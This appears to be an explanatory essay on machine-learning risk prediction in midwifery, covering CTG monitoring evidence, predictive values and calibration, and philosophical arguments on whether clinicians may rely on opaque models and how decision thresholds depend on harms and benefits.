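# Machine-learning risk prediction in midwifery: opacity, trust and the justification of clinical decisions

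## Risk assessment in maternity care and what a prediction model adds

Machine-learning risk prediction in midwifery uses computer programs fitted to the records of past pregnancies to estimate how likely a complication is in a new one. The complication might be dangerously high blood pressure, a baby running short of oxygen in labour, or an induction (a labour that staff start artificially) that ends in a caesarean. Midwives, who are the main carers of women in labour in many European countries, see these estimates, as do obstetricians, the doctors who take over when complications arise, and sonographers, who carry out the ultrasound scans. Clinicians were sorting pregnancies by risk long before machine learning, and a predicted risk matters mostly because of what happens as a result of that sorting.

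### Sorting pregnancies by risk

Risk assessment starts before the first appointment. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, says the referral form should help identify risk factors, including some, such as smoking, that a woman and her carers can address early. According to GPnotebook, a reference site for family doctors, a woman found at the first full check to be at risk of diabetes in pregnancy is offered a glucose test between 24 and 28 weeks. A woman at risk of pre-eclampsia, a disorder of high blood pressure that can harm both her and the baby, is advised to take aspirin. Women with medical concerns are referred to an obstetrician or another specialist. In Australia, every woman who books into a public hospital also has a risk assessment. Brown, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Antenatal Risk Stratification Match Initial and Eventual Model of Care Allocation?*,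 used the Australian College of Midwives' three categories, A, B and C, to study where women then went for their care.

Later in pregnancy, a "high risk" label can lead to much more serious interventions than a tablet. Magee, von Dadelszen and Nicolaides (2026), in *The inverted pyramid of care in modern-day obstetrics*, argue for moving risk assessment to the first third of pregnancy. They discuss induction at 38 weeks for a baby whose estimated weight is above the 95th percentile. Vasa praevia, a rare condition in which unprotected fetal blood vessels lie near the cervix, calls for a planned caesarean before term. A high predicted risk of pre-eclampsia at 35 to 36 weeks may lead to an earlier date for the birth.

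Traditionally a clinician sorts by checklist: one strong risk factor, or a few weaker ones, and the woman is high risk. A risk prediction model replaces the checklist with a formula or program that weighs the factors together and returns a probability. Magee and colleagues give a comparison that shows the gain at its clearest. At 36 weeks, the British checklist catches about a third of the women who will develop pre-eclampsia at term, if it labels 10% of all women high risk. A model that combines a woman's history, her blood pressure and two proteins from the placenta catches about three-quarters while labelling the same 10%. Midwives and doctors would have as many women to follow up as before, and more of them would be the right ones. (Magee and colleagues add that many of the studies behind their proposals come from a few research groups in wealthy settings.)

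Checklists can miss most of the women who go on to have bad outcomes, as *Risk stratification during antenatal care failed to identify most mothers who experienced adverse pregnancy outcomes* (2025) found in Kakamega County, Kenya. Its introduction identifies the assumption behind all such sorting, that factors associated with bad outcomes across a population will also predict them for one woman. Where the nearest hospital is far away, wrongly classifying a woman as low risk can be the dangerous error, because it sends her to give birth in a clinic that cannot handle an emergency.

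### Cardiotocography

Once labour begins, midwives assess risk mainly by monitoring the fetal heartbeat, to notice a baby who is short of oxygen before the shortage does damage. In intermittent auscultation, the midwife listens at intervals with a trumpet-shaped Pinard stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. Alternatively, she can attach a cardiotocograph (CTG), which continuously records the fetal heart rate and the mother's contractions on a graph called the trace.

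The English guideline, NICE's *Fetal monitoring in labour* (2022), last updated in March 2026, bases the choice between intermittent listening and continuous CTG on the woman's risk. If her risk is low, the midwife offers to listen to the baby's heartbeat after a contraction for at least a minute, every 15 minutes at first and every 5 minutes in the second stage. Continuous CTG is for women with any of many risk factors, including an earlier caesarean, diabetes that needs medication, a breech baby, and reduced movements in the day before labour. Other risk factors arise during labour, such as fever, meconium (the baby's first stool) in the waters, an epidural, or the use of the drug oxytocin to strengthen contractions. A woman who starts labour at low risk can therefore become eligible for continuous CTG because she asked for an epidural to relieve pain.

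To read a trace, the midwife or doctor grades four features by the scheme that NICE sets out.

| Feature | White | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractions | Fewer than 5 in 10 minutes | 5 or more in 10 minutes, or contractions of 2 minutes or longer | (no red grade) |
| Baseline heart rate (beats a minute) | Stable, 110 to 160 | 100 to 109, or a rise of 20 or more, or no clear baseline | Below 100 or above 160 |
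| Variability (small swings around the baseline, in beats a minute) | 5 to 25 | Below 5 for 30 to 50 minutes, or above 25 for up to 10 minutes | Below 5 for more than 50 minutes, above 25 for more than 10 minutes, or a smooth wave |
| Decelerations (temporary slowings) | None, early ones, or variable ones without worrying characteristics | Variable ones with worrying characteristics: repetitive for under 30 minutes, or non-repetitive for over 30 | The same, repetitive for over 30 minutes; late ones; or a single one of 3 minutes or more |

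A trace with four white ratings is normal, and one amber rating makes it suspicious. One red or two ambers make it pathological, and the midwife must then urgently call an obstetrician and a senior midwife. They rule out an emergency such as a prolapsed cord and try simple measures, such as turning the woman on her side or stopping oxytocin. If the trace stays pathological, they consider speeding up the birth, which can mean forceps or a caesarean. NICE also says the trace is "not a standalone diagnostic tool" and that staff must read it together with everything else they know about the labour.

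People who apply such grids to the same trace often disagree. In *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines*, Neri, Ramirez Zegarra and colleagues (2025) gave six midwives in Parma the last hour of 100 traces and asked them to apply an international three-class scheme much like the English one. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when readers agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Overall kappa was 0.35. It was 0.50 for "normal" and 0.25 for "suspicious", the class where a midwife most needs a reliable second opinion. Kappa was 0.55 among the three junior midwives and 0.18 among the three seniors. Neri and colleagues suspect that juniors keep to the written rules while seniors draw on experience. Six volunteers in one hospital are weak evidence for that, and the study did not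 check the readings against the babies' condition, so the juniors may have agreed on wrong readings.

Studies differ on which part of reading a CTG causes the most disagreement. Agreement on variability was low in the Parma study (0.20), and the review *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* (2025) cites work that found almost no agreement on it (0.01) but agreement of 0.75 on the baseline. In *Interobserver agreement* (2025), Rovas, Minkauskiene and colleagues had six clinicians read 84 traces from labours with meconium and found better agreement on single features than on the overall verdict. If that holds generally, some of the disagreement arises when readers combine the features into a verdict. Computers combine features consistently, which is one reason developers have built programs to read CTGs and researchers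 have tested some of them in randomised trials.

Consistent reading would help only if the trace carries useful information, and the trials of CTG are discouraging on this point. The standard synthesis is Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)*, which Alfirevic and colleagues updated in 2017 without finding any new trials. It pools 13 trials with over 37,000 women, and all but one trial compared continuous CTG with intermittent listening. Women on continuous CTG had 63% more caesareans (risk ratio 1.63, 95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.07) and 15% more births by forceps or suction. Their babies had half as many seizures (0.50, 0.31 to 0.80), though seizures were rare, at about one in 500 births. There was no clear difference in deaths (0.86, 0.59 to 1.23) or cerebral palsy (1.75, 0.84 to 3.63).

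MDedge's *How does electronic fetal heart rate monitoring affect labor and delivery outcomes* estimates from Cochrane data that there is one fewer seizure and 11 more caesareans for every 628 women on continuous monitoring. It is uncertain whether avoiding that seizure matters in the long run. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* (Ostrem-Niemcewicz, Holm and Kane Low, 2026), a bulletin of the American midwives' college, cites a follow-up at age four of babies who had had seizures, in which equal numbers of children from each group had cerebral palsy.

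"No clear difference" is a weaker finding than "no difference". The interval above for deaths is compatible with CTG preventing two deaths in five, but also with CTG causing some. Most of the trials date from before 1994, only two were of high quality, and a single trial from 1985 supplied about a third of the women. A later synthesis by Bassel Al Wattar of Warwick Medical School and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. It compared ten methods of monitoring across 33 trials and 118,863 women, according to MDedge. Healio's *Intermittent auscultation may reduce risk for emergency cesarean delivery* (2021) reports that the synthesis found fewer emergency caesareans with intermittent listening and no added harm to mothers or babies.

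The newest review, *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies* (Tome, Lovers and colleagues, 2026), covers a narrower practice, the short CTG that many hospitals run on every low-risk woman at admission. It pooled five trials with 16,341 women. Admission CTG led to more continuous monitoring afterwards (1.23, 1.05 to 1.44) but did not improve outcomes. It did not clearly increase caesareans (1.09, 0.86 to 1.37), and Tome and colleagues consider earlier worries about this overstated. Their finding does not change the caesarean result for continuous CTG throughout labour.

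Many maternity units nevertheless use CTG on low-risk women. Begley, Begley and Smith (2021), in *Shared decision-making and maternity care in the deep learning age*, attribute this partly to fear of litigation, since a paper trace looks like proof that the baby was well. They describe how an instrument meant to inform decisions became a "decider", and how some women in labour felt that staff were attending to the monitor instead of to them. This history is relevant to anyone introducing a new risk estimate into the labour room.

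### How developers fit a model

Most of these models are built by supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes. Suppose developers want to predict acidaemia, a low pH in the newborn's cord blood that indicates oxygen shortage during labour. For each of many thousand past births, they collect features of the trace, the mother's age and the length of the pregnancy as inputs. They also need a label for each birth, in this case whether the cord pH fell below a cut-off such as 7.1. The developers choose the label, and their choice matters. *Artificial Intelligence in Obstetrics* (Deuster and Khalil, 2026) describes a Google project that predicted both cord pH, which a machine measures, and Apgar scores, which a clinician assigns by looking at the newborn.

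Next comes fitting. In logistic regression, about the simplest method, the program gives each input *x* a weight *b* and computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)),

which always lies between 0 and 1. It begins with arbitrary weights, so its first probabilities are useless. For every past birth it then works out a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what really happened. If a baby had acidaemia and the program had put the chance at 90%, the penalty is about 0.1; had it said 1%, the penalty would be 4.6. The program nudges the weights in whatever direction lowers the total penalty, and repeats this until further nudging stops helping. A deep neural network learns by the same kind of repetition. Its inputs, though, pass through layers of intermediate quantities, with so many weights between them that it can pick up a great number of faint regularities in combination.

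The fitted model gives a probability for each new labour, but someone must still choose the threshold above which that probability counts as an alarm. Magee and colleagues treat this choice as a policy decision that depends on how serious the condition is, how safe and costly the next test is, how well treatment works and the health system's capacity. In screening for Down syndrome, for example, programmes aimed to label only 5% of women positive when a positive result led to an invasive test with a small risk of miscarriage. Some now accept 13%, because the next test can be a blood test.

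### Ten thousand births

A model's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Both can be high while most alarms are false. For example, if an outcome occurs in 1% of 10,000 births, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which would be a very good result in this field, would flag 90 true cases and 990 non-cases.

| | Outcome occurs | Outcome does not occur | Total |
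|---|---|---|---|
| Model raises an alarm | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Model raises no alarm | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are true cases, is 90 out of 1,080, or 8.3%, so eleven in twelve alarms are false. The healthy group is so large that a 10% error rate among its 9,900 members produces 990 false alarms, far more than the 90 true ones. If the outcome occurred in 10% of births instead of 1%, half of the same model's alarms would be correct. At 1%, with sensitivity unchanged, specificity would have to rise to about 99.1% to achieve the same result. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is misleading here because a program that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

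Ostrem-Niemcewicz and colleagues note that most abnormal CTG patterns also have a low positive predictive value for acidaemia, although a normal trace is a very good sign that the baby has enough oxygen at that moment.

Real models often do worse than the one in the table. The Fetal Medicine Foundation's pre-eclampsia model, among the best known in the field, combines a woman's history with her blood pressure, an ultrasound measure of blood flow to the womb and a placental protein. Deuster and Khalil report a test of it on more than 8,000 American women expecting their first baby, with a sensitivity of 64.0% and a specificity of 72.5% for pre-eclampsia that leads to birth before term. In 10,000 pregnancies with 100 cases, the model would give 64 true alarms, 36 missed cases and about 2,700 false alarms. An alarm would raise a woman's chance of having this form of pre-eclampsia from 1% to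 2.3%.

Whether that is enough to justify treatment depends on the treatment. Magee and colleagues give a more favourable figure for the Foundation's model, which at 11 to 13 weeks detects 75% of these cases when it flags 10% of women. If there are 8 cases per 1,000 pregnancies, the model would flag 1,000 of 10,000 women, and 60 of those would be true cases. Nightly low-dose aspirin prevents about 60% of such cases, so treating all 1,000 women might spare 36 of them the disease, while 940 would take a cheap tablet they did not need. Few people would find that a hard choice, but a 6% chance that a flagged woman will develop the disease would look very different as grounds for a caesarean.

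Two further measures describe the probabilities themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about five in a hundred of the women it places at 5% risk will have the outcome. A model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability it gives would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but every woman would be told a risk half as large as it should be. For a midwife helping a woman weigh a 4% risk against an induction, calibration is arguably more important than the AUC, yet researchers who study these models often neglect it. In the American test, the Foundation's model had an AUC of 0.75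 and underestimated risk until the researchers recalibrated it.

That test was an external validation, which tries a model on people from a place or period outside its training data. Deuster and Khalil found that such tests are scarce in obstetrics and usually disappointing, with an AUC above 0.90 on the developers' own data often dropping to between 0.70 and 0.80 elsewhere. Patients, scanners, routines and the frequency of the outcome all differ between hospitals. A midwife in another town can therefore infer rather little about her next alarm from a figure measured at the developers' hospital.

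### Three kinds of opacity

All these measures describe how a model performs over many women. They don't show how it reached its estimate for one of them, and often nobody at the bedside can tell. This is usually called opacity: people who use or build a model cannot follow how it reached an output. In a 2016 article, the sociologist of technology Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. One is secrecy, as when a company keeps its formula or data confidential. Another is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read the formula even if it is public. The third is the complexity of the working model. Begley and colleagues, who apply Burrell's analysis to maternity care, place deep learning in this third category. People may be able to understand the code and the data, but no one can follow how the two interact in a trained network.

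A midwife can face all of these kinds of opacity at once, and during a labour they feel the same, because she sees a percentage on a screen and cannot tell how it was produced. They differ in who could help her. The manufacturer can end secrecy by publishing the model. A statistician or a training course can make up for missing skill, and that is all she would need for a published logistic regression, since each weight shows how its input changes the result. No colleague can give her the same help with a deep network, because even the engineers who built it cannot trace how the network produced its result. They can offer her a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the prediction, but the value of such explanations is disputed.

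A midwife who sees an alarm might want to know how often such alarms prove right in a unit like hers, whether anyone has tested the model on women like the one in front of her, what in this labour raised the predicted risk, and whether mothers and babies fare better when staff act on the prediction. Some of these questions can be answered well without the others, and if the model is opaque, she may never learn what raised the risk. Which answers must a clinician have before acting on the prediction?

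## Philosophical arguments: may a clinician rely on a prediction nobody can explain?

Philosophers have debated this question mostly with cancer scans and drugs in mind, but their arguments apply equally to labour. Suppose a midwife is caring for a woman whose CTG trace is suspicious, with a single amber feature. A program attached to the monitor shows an 80% risk of acidaemia but no reasons for it, and neither her colleagues nor the manufacturer's engineers could supply any. From the trace alone, she would have estimated a far lower risk. May she believe the figure, and if she does, what may she do?

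### The conflict with shared decision-making

Bjerring and Busch argue in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* that a clinician faces a dilemma if an opaque system is good enough. Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Some AI systems will come to outperform clinicians in accuracy, reliability and knowledge.
2. A clinician who knows that a source is better than she is in these respects ought, other things being equal, to bring her verdict into line with it, as a family doctor does with a specialist's reading of a scan.
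3. Many of the best systems are opaque, and no expert anywhere can explain why a given input leads to a given output.
4. A clinician who follows such a system therefore cannot tell a patient why her risk is high, or why one treatment ranks above another.
5. Shared decision-making requires that the patient has information she can understand and reason with, including the reasons behind a recommendation.
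6. So following opaque systems undermines shared decision-making.

They illustrate this with an imaginary patient, Mary. A network that uses hundreds of variables, and is far more accurate than any human expert, estimates her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. Her doctor believes the estimate, but when Mary asks why *her* risk is so high, he can only point to the network's track record.

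Bjerring and Busch's phrase "other things being equal" is an important concession that other factors can override the duty to follow the system. A clinician may have practical know-how that nobody can encode, patients may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis, and a recommended treatment may clash with what the patient values. They then set these factors aside and argue as if the duty held.

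They are harder to set aside in the labour room. The duty applies to a system with both superior knowledge and superior accuracy, and a program that reads only the trace lacks the superior knowledge. The midwife can see whether there is meconium in the waters, how the woman is coping, and whether the sensor has slipped and is picking up the mother's pulse. Bjerring and Busch mention a study of eye scans in which the difference between a network and the specialists shrank considerably once the specialists had the notes and history they normally use. A midwife with evidence that the program lacks has no duty to adopt its 80% unchanged, but she has a reason to move her own estimate towards it, perhaps a long way.

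It is also debatable how much the woman needs to know about why the figure is 80%. If she is deciding about a caesarean, she needs to know how likely her baby is to be in trouble, how often such figures prove right, and what the operation would mean for her. The midwife can tell her all this without looking inside the model, if someone has measured it. Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation, together with further support, can provide the kind of explainability that patients and doctors need to decide for themselves.

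A midwife does, though, have a practical reason to want a cause. If oxytocin is making the contractions come too fast, the remedy is to stop the drip; if the baby is lying on its cord, turning the woman may help. She can't work out which to try from a prediction of 80% alone. She needs to know the cause of the baby's trouble, and an account of which inputs raised the model's output would give her that only if those inputs happened to track the cause.

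### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine doesn't generally meet the standard that critics of opaque models set. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it remains uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so careful testing is often a better guide than explanation. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) reports London's conclusion that a general preference for simpler but less accurate models is a "lethal prejudice", unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. It also cites a study with citizens' juries, whose members were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

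On this view, the midwife may rely on the 80% if the program has proved more accurate than the alternatives. Refusing to rely on it because it gives no reasons would mean missing at-risk babies the program would have identified.

Continuous CTG, an example from maternity care, supports London's argument, arguably better than lithium does. The explanation of how it works was persuasive, since shortage of oxygen does change a baby's heart rate. Yet the trials that Cochrane pooled found more caesareans and only an uncertain benefit for babies, so that explanation was little help in predicting whether using CTG would improve outcomes.

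The comparison with drugs also sets a demanding standard for models. Doctors rely on a drug with an unknown mechanism because trials have shown that patients who take it do better. The evidence for a prediction model is usually much weaker, showing only that its outputs matched the outcomes in a set of old records. A prediction of 80% from a model tested only in this way is comparable to a drug that looks promising in the laboratory.

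Bjerring and Busch reply to London that ordinary medical ignorance is less severe than the opacity of a deep network. A doctor who can't explain a blood test can usually find someone who can. Even when nobody understands how a drug works, she can tell her patient how large its effect was in trials and what kinds of people took part. A deep network might base its prediction on a combination of education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy that nobody could make sense of.

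The point about trial participants is weaker than it looks, because a validation study provides the same kind of facts about a model: which women it covered, in which hospitals, and how often the predictions were right. The objection about the jumble of variables is better. A midwife who knows which inputs matter can notice when a woman is unusual in one of them. If the model mixes its variables in a way she can't read, she has to trust that the validation study included enough similar women.

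### Belief without transparency

London's argument leaves open what exactly makes an unexplained output believable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, answer with computational reliabilism, a theory that Durán and Nico Formanek first developed for computer simulations. It descends from reliabilism in general philosophy, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see in good light without knowing how the retina works. In the same way, Durán and Jongsma argue, clinicians may believe the output of an algorithm if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not anyone can follow its workings. (They call this trust, though it is closer to what other philosophers call reliance.)

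Nobody can observe reliability directly, so they adopt four indicators of it from Durán and Formanek. The right-hand column applies each indicator to the midwife's program.

| Indicator | What it involves | For the acidaemia program |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing results with known solutions and with real-world data | Comparing predicted risks with measured cord pH, including at other hospitals |
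| Robustness analysis | Checking that a result is not an artefact of the model's set-up | Seeing whether the 80% survives a few seconds of lost signal or a retrained model |
| History of implementations | A record of where such systems have succeeded and failed | How earlier versions and similar programs did on other labour wards |
| Expert knowledge | Judgement by people who know the field | Midwives and obstetricians reviewing its alarms and misses |

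A midwife would need validation evidence for readings like the one in front of her, and high readings are rare. Suppose a test on several thousand births included only 20 labours with readings near 80%, and 16 of those babies had acidaemia. The observed rate of 80% matches the prediction, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that transparency could instead justify relying on a prediction. A post-hoc explanation, such as a heat map, comes from a second algorithm that may be as opaque as the first, so the clinician needs a reason to trust it too. This is a good argument against relying on such explanations, but it has little force against an interpretable model such as a short logistic regression, which needs no second algorithm to explain it.

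Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* that the theory is supposed to do without transparency, yet Durán and Jongsma at one point call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma repeat that no one has to look inside the algorithm. They say that indicators can be added to their list, and that different indicators support different degrees of trust. They want physicians at least to be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. The midwife would meet that requirement by checking that the program had a clean signal.

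Durán does not think statistical performance alone is enough. In a later chapter, *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) sorts the indicators into technical performance, scientific practice and the social processes by which a field comes to accept a method. He discusses a network that two computer scientists trained in 2016 on some 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. Its AUC was 0.954, and its accuracy fell to 48% when they retrained it on random labels, so it had evidently found some pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on that basis, since no sound body of knowledge connects faces with crime. There is much better reason to rely on the acidaemia program, because physiologists have independent grounds for linking the heart rate to oxygen. The program would lose that advantage if it turned out to have learned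 something else from the recordings.

Several critics accept the general idea but argue that it leaves too much out. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the reliable process has to include the person who reads the output. Their example is a rescue robot that labels an object "door, 100%". An engineer who knows the system's limits will treat that label with caution, while a novice may take it as certain. Two midwives could likewise form different beliefs from the same 80% prediction, one justified and the other not. Schmidt and Blatt add that most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves and have to depend on certification, which seems right for a midwife during a shift.

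Véliz and colleagues worry that a model can become unreliable as circumstances change, whereas aspirin, they note, works by the same mechanism from one year to the next. They imagine a cancer model that learns, correctly, that people near a toxic factory tend to have severe disease. The factory closes, but the model still gives high risks, and patients have surgery they don't need. Such overtreatment is hard to spot, and would be hard to spot on labour wards too. If the 80% prediction leads to a quick caesarean and the baby is born with a normal pH, staff may conclude that they acted just in time, but a false alarm would have looked the same. Staff could therefore learn little about the program's reliability from its record in use, and Véliz and colleagues conclude that only randomised trials can expose overtreatment.

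Another objection, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is that a few egregious errors should make people withdraw their confidence in an algorithm, however seldom such errors occur. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* defends computational reliabilism against this objection. For the midwife the dispute is less deep than it sounds, because what matters is the total harm the errors do. A program that shows a 1% risk for a baby in obvious distress once in 5,000 labours might still be worth having if staff would notice the distress anyway.

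Even a reliable program gives the midwife only a reason that other evidence can outweigh. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) says that reliability provides "defeasible reasons" to use an output in deliberation and action. It also proposes a further indicator, complementarity, in which a person and a system together do better than either would alone. This account of the midwife's position seems more modest and believable than a duty to align her verdict with the program's. It still leaves open whether the program has inherited mistakes from the clinicians whose records trained it.

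### When the less accurate model may be better

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretable models on different grounds. They grant that opaque systems can be acceptable, but question whether the more accurate of two models will do patients more good. How much a model helps patients depends on what clinicians do with it, and clinicians often disregard systems they can't understand. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. People reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially if they are experts or have watched it make a mistake.

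A trial in Copenhagen fits this account. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a network that analysed emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to a likely cardiac arrest, without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it was faster and more sensitive than the dispatchers. But in a randomised trial with live calls, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without them. Nobody studied why, but Hildt thinks the lack of explanation may have contributed, as may poor training or the large number of false alerts, which an explanation would not have reduced.

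Some invented figures show how the argument would work on a labour ward. Of 100 babies with acidaemia, an opaque program flags 90 and a simpler, interpretable one flags 80. If staff act on 60% of the opaque program's correct alarms and 80% of the interpretable program's, the opaque program leads to help for 54 babies and the interpretable one for 64, ten more. The result depends on those response rates, however, and staff who respond more readily to explained alarms may do so even when the alarms are false, which would lead to unnecessary operations. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that interpretable models may do better in some cases, and philosophical argument can't establish how many.

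They also suggest that clinicians may not need high accuracy from a tool that draws their attention to something they will then judge for themselves. One pathologist in a study they cite wanted only a rough idea of which areas of a slide looked suspicious. A midwife who treats the 80% as a prompt to look again at the trace would be using the tool in this way, and seeing which ten minutes of the trace to look at would help her more than a slightly better AUC.

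The sacrifice of accuracy may also be unnecessary. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models can often match the accuracy of deep networks, particularly on structured data with meaningful features. Blood pressure, age and obstetric history fit that description better than a raw heart-rate signal does, though developers can first extract features such as decelerations from the signal. Where Rudin is right, there is no need to choose between London and his critics, and little reason to show the midwife an unexplained figure.

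### A second model that gives medical reasons

Hatherley and colleagues complain that post-hoc methods explain how a model reached an output but neglect whether the output is any good. *Three observations about justifying AI* (Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2022) tries to fill this gap. An opaque model makes the prediction, and a second algorithm offers a medical justification for it without claiming to describe how the first model works. Muralidharan and colleagues compare this to existing software for identifying birds, which supports the label "Western Grebe" by pointing to the long white neck, yellow beak and red eyes in the picture.

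The midwife might see "80%: variability below 5 for 55 minutes, with late decelerations". She can check that against the trace and repeat it to the woman and the obstetrician. Muralidharan and colleagues say that if the justification is nonsense, that is evidence that the first model has gone wrong. Their example is a well-known model that rated people with asthma as less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, and a doctor who saw the reasoning would have spotted the problem.

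They also give reasons to want justifications even from a highly reliable system. A patient who is denied chemotherapy deserves a better answer than that the algorithm is rarely wrong. Clinicians who understand a case can also adapt when something unexpected happens, while a model may be reliable only in familiar conditions.

The second model gives less protection the more often it can make a false alarm sound convincing. Suppose that 100 labours have a well-calibrated reading of 80%, so that 80 alarms are true and 20 are false, and that the model finds a plausible justification for 76 of the true ones. If it also finds one for 16 of the false alarms, 83% of the alarms with plausible justifications are true, which is barely above the original 80%. Dismissing the other eight alarms would be dangerous, because half of them are also true. If the model can justify only 4 of the false alarms,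 a plausible justification raises the chance that an alarm is true from 80% to 95%. Developers could measure how often the model justifies false alarms, and without that measurement its justifications deserve little weight.

Muralidharan and colleagues recognise the danger of dismissing true alarms. They write that because medical knowledge is incomplete, the best decision will sometimes have no plausible justification. They consider letting the patient choose between the clinician's reasoned advice and the algorithm's more reliable but unexplained advice. This would sometimes suit a woman deciding a week ahead whether to be induced. It works less well for a woman who is exhausted and has minutes to decide, or when two women need the only free operating theatre.

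### From believing a risk to acting on it

The arguments so far have mostly concerned whether the midwife may believe the 80%. Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Among doctors who believe the prediction, some would start antibiotics at once to be safe, and others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects.

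A standard piece of decision analysis shows what they disagree about. Let *p* be the probability that the patient is a true case. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a case, compared with leaving it untreated, and *H* the harm of treating a non-case. Treating then brings *B* with probability *p* and costs *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected gain is

pB − (1 − p)H = (H + B)p − H.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than

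p* = H / (H + B),

which is the treatment threshold. If the harm and the benefit are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, it is 1%. The doctors who give antibiotics early put *B* high relative to *H*, and those who wait do the reverse.

The values in the next table are illustrative. One unit is the harm of taking nightly aspirin for months without needing it.

| Action | H | B | Threshold p* |
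|---|---|---|---|
| Low-dose aspirin against pre-eclampsia | 1 | 119 | 0.8% |
| Asking an obstetrician to review the trace | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Emergency caesarean for suspected acidaemia | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The aspirin calculation assumes that avoiding early pre-eclampsia is worth 200 units. Aspirin prevents about 60% of cases, so for a woman who would otherwise develop the condition it is worth 120 units on average, minus 1 for taking the tablets. This makes aspirin worthwhile above a risk of about 0.8%. On the more favourable estimate, women flagged by the Fetal Medicine Foundation's model have a 6% risk, seven times that threshold. Even in the disappointing American test, the risk was 2.3% among flagged women and about 0.5% among the others, so the model still put the two groups on the correct sides of the threshold, and hardly anyone needs an explanation of the prediction before taking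 the tablet.

For the caesarean, count a needless emergency operation as 100 units of harm and a lasting injury to the baby as 10,000. Many babies with a low cord pH come to no lasting harm, so suppose the operation prevents such an injury in 2% of true cases. That benefit is worth 200 units, minus the 100 units of harm the operation does to the mother in any event, so *B* is 100 and the threshold is 50%, well below the midwife's 80%. If the operation prevented injury in only 1.25% of true cases, *B* would fall to 25 and the threshold would rise to 80%; at 4%, the threshold would be 25%. Neither the program's output nor an explanation of it would show how often the operation prevents injury.

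The midwife's own decision is easier, because she doesn't perform caesareans. She can call someone, turn the woman or stop the oxytocin, and these actions have low thresholds. Even an alarm with an 8.3% chance of being right, as in the earlier example of 10,000 births, would justify a call. (If such calls come every hour, obstetricians will start to ignore them, and *H* will no longer be 1.) So she may fetch help because of the unexplained 80%, even if it doesn't yet entitle anyone to operate.

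*H* and *B* also depend partly on the woman's values. If she hopes for several more children, a scar on her womb matters more to her, and she might count a needless caesarean as 160 units. With the total benefit to the baby unchanged at 200, *B* is 40 and her threshold is 80%. Her values can therefore inform a shared decision even if the model is opaque, which partly answers Bjerring and Busch, but the program must show a probability. An alarm that simply recommends delivery has somebody else's threshold built into it, and Véliz and colleagues rightly object that opaque recommendations can hide value judgements from the people who should be making them.

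### How the cost of error raises the standard of evidence

The threshold assumes that the midwife knows *p*. In practice she has a figure that may be wrong, so how much evidence should she want for it? Philosophers of science discuss this question in terms of inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. The argument is that one should demand more evidence before accepting a hypothesis if a mistake would have serious consequences.

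Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies this to opaque models. It concludes that higher stakes call for more outside evidence connecting the model to what it supposedly detects, and for more transparency about the patterns it uses. Sullivan contrasts a network that recognises melanoma with one said to detect sexual orientation from photographs. Doctors already know that the look of a mole can be a sign of cancer. The second model had no such support and could do great social harm. When its makers looked at which parts of the pictures it used, they found that it depended heavily on make-up and hairstyle instead of the facial structure they were interested in.

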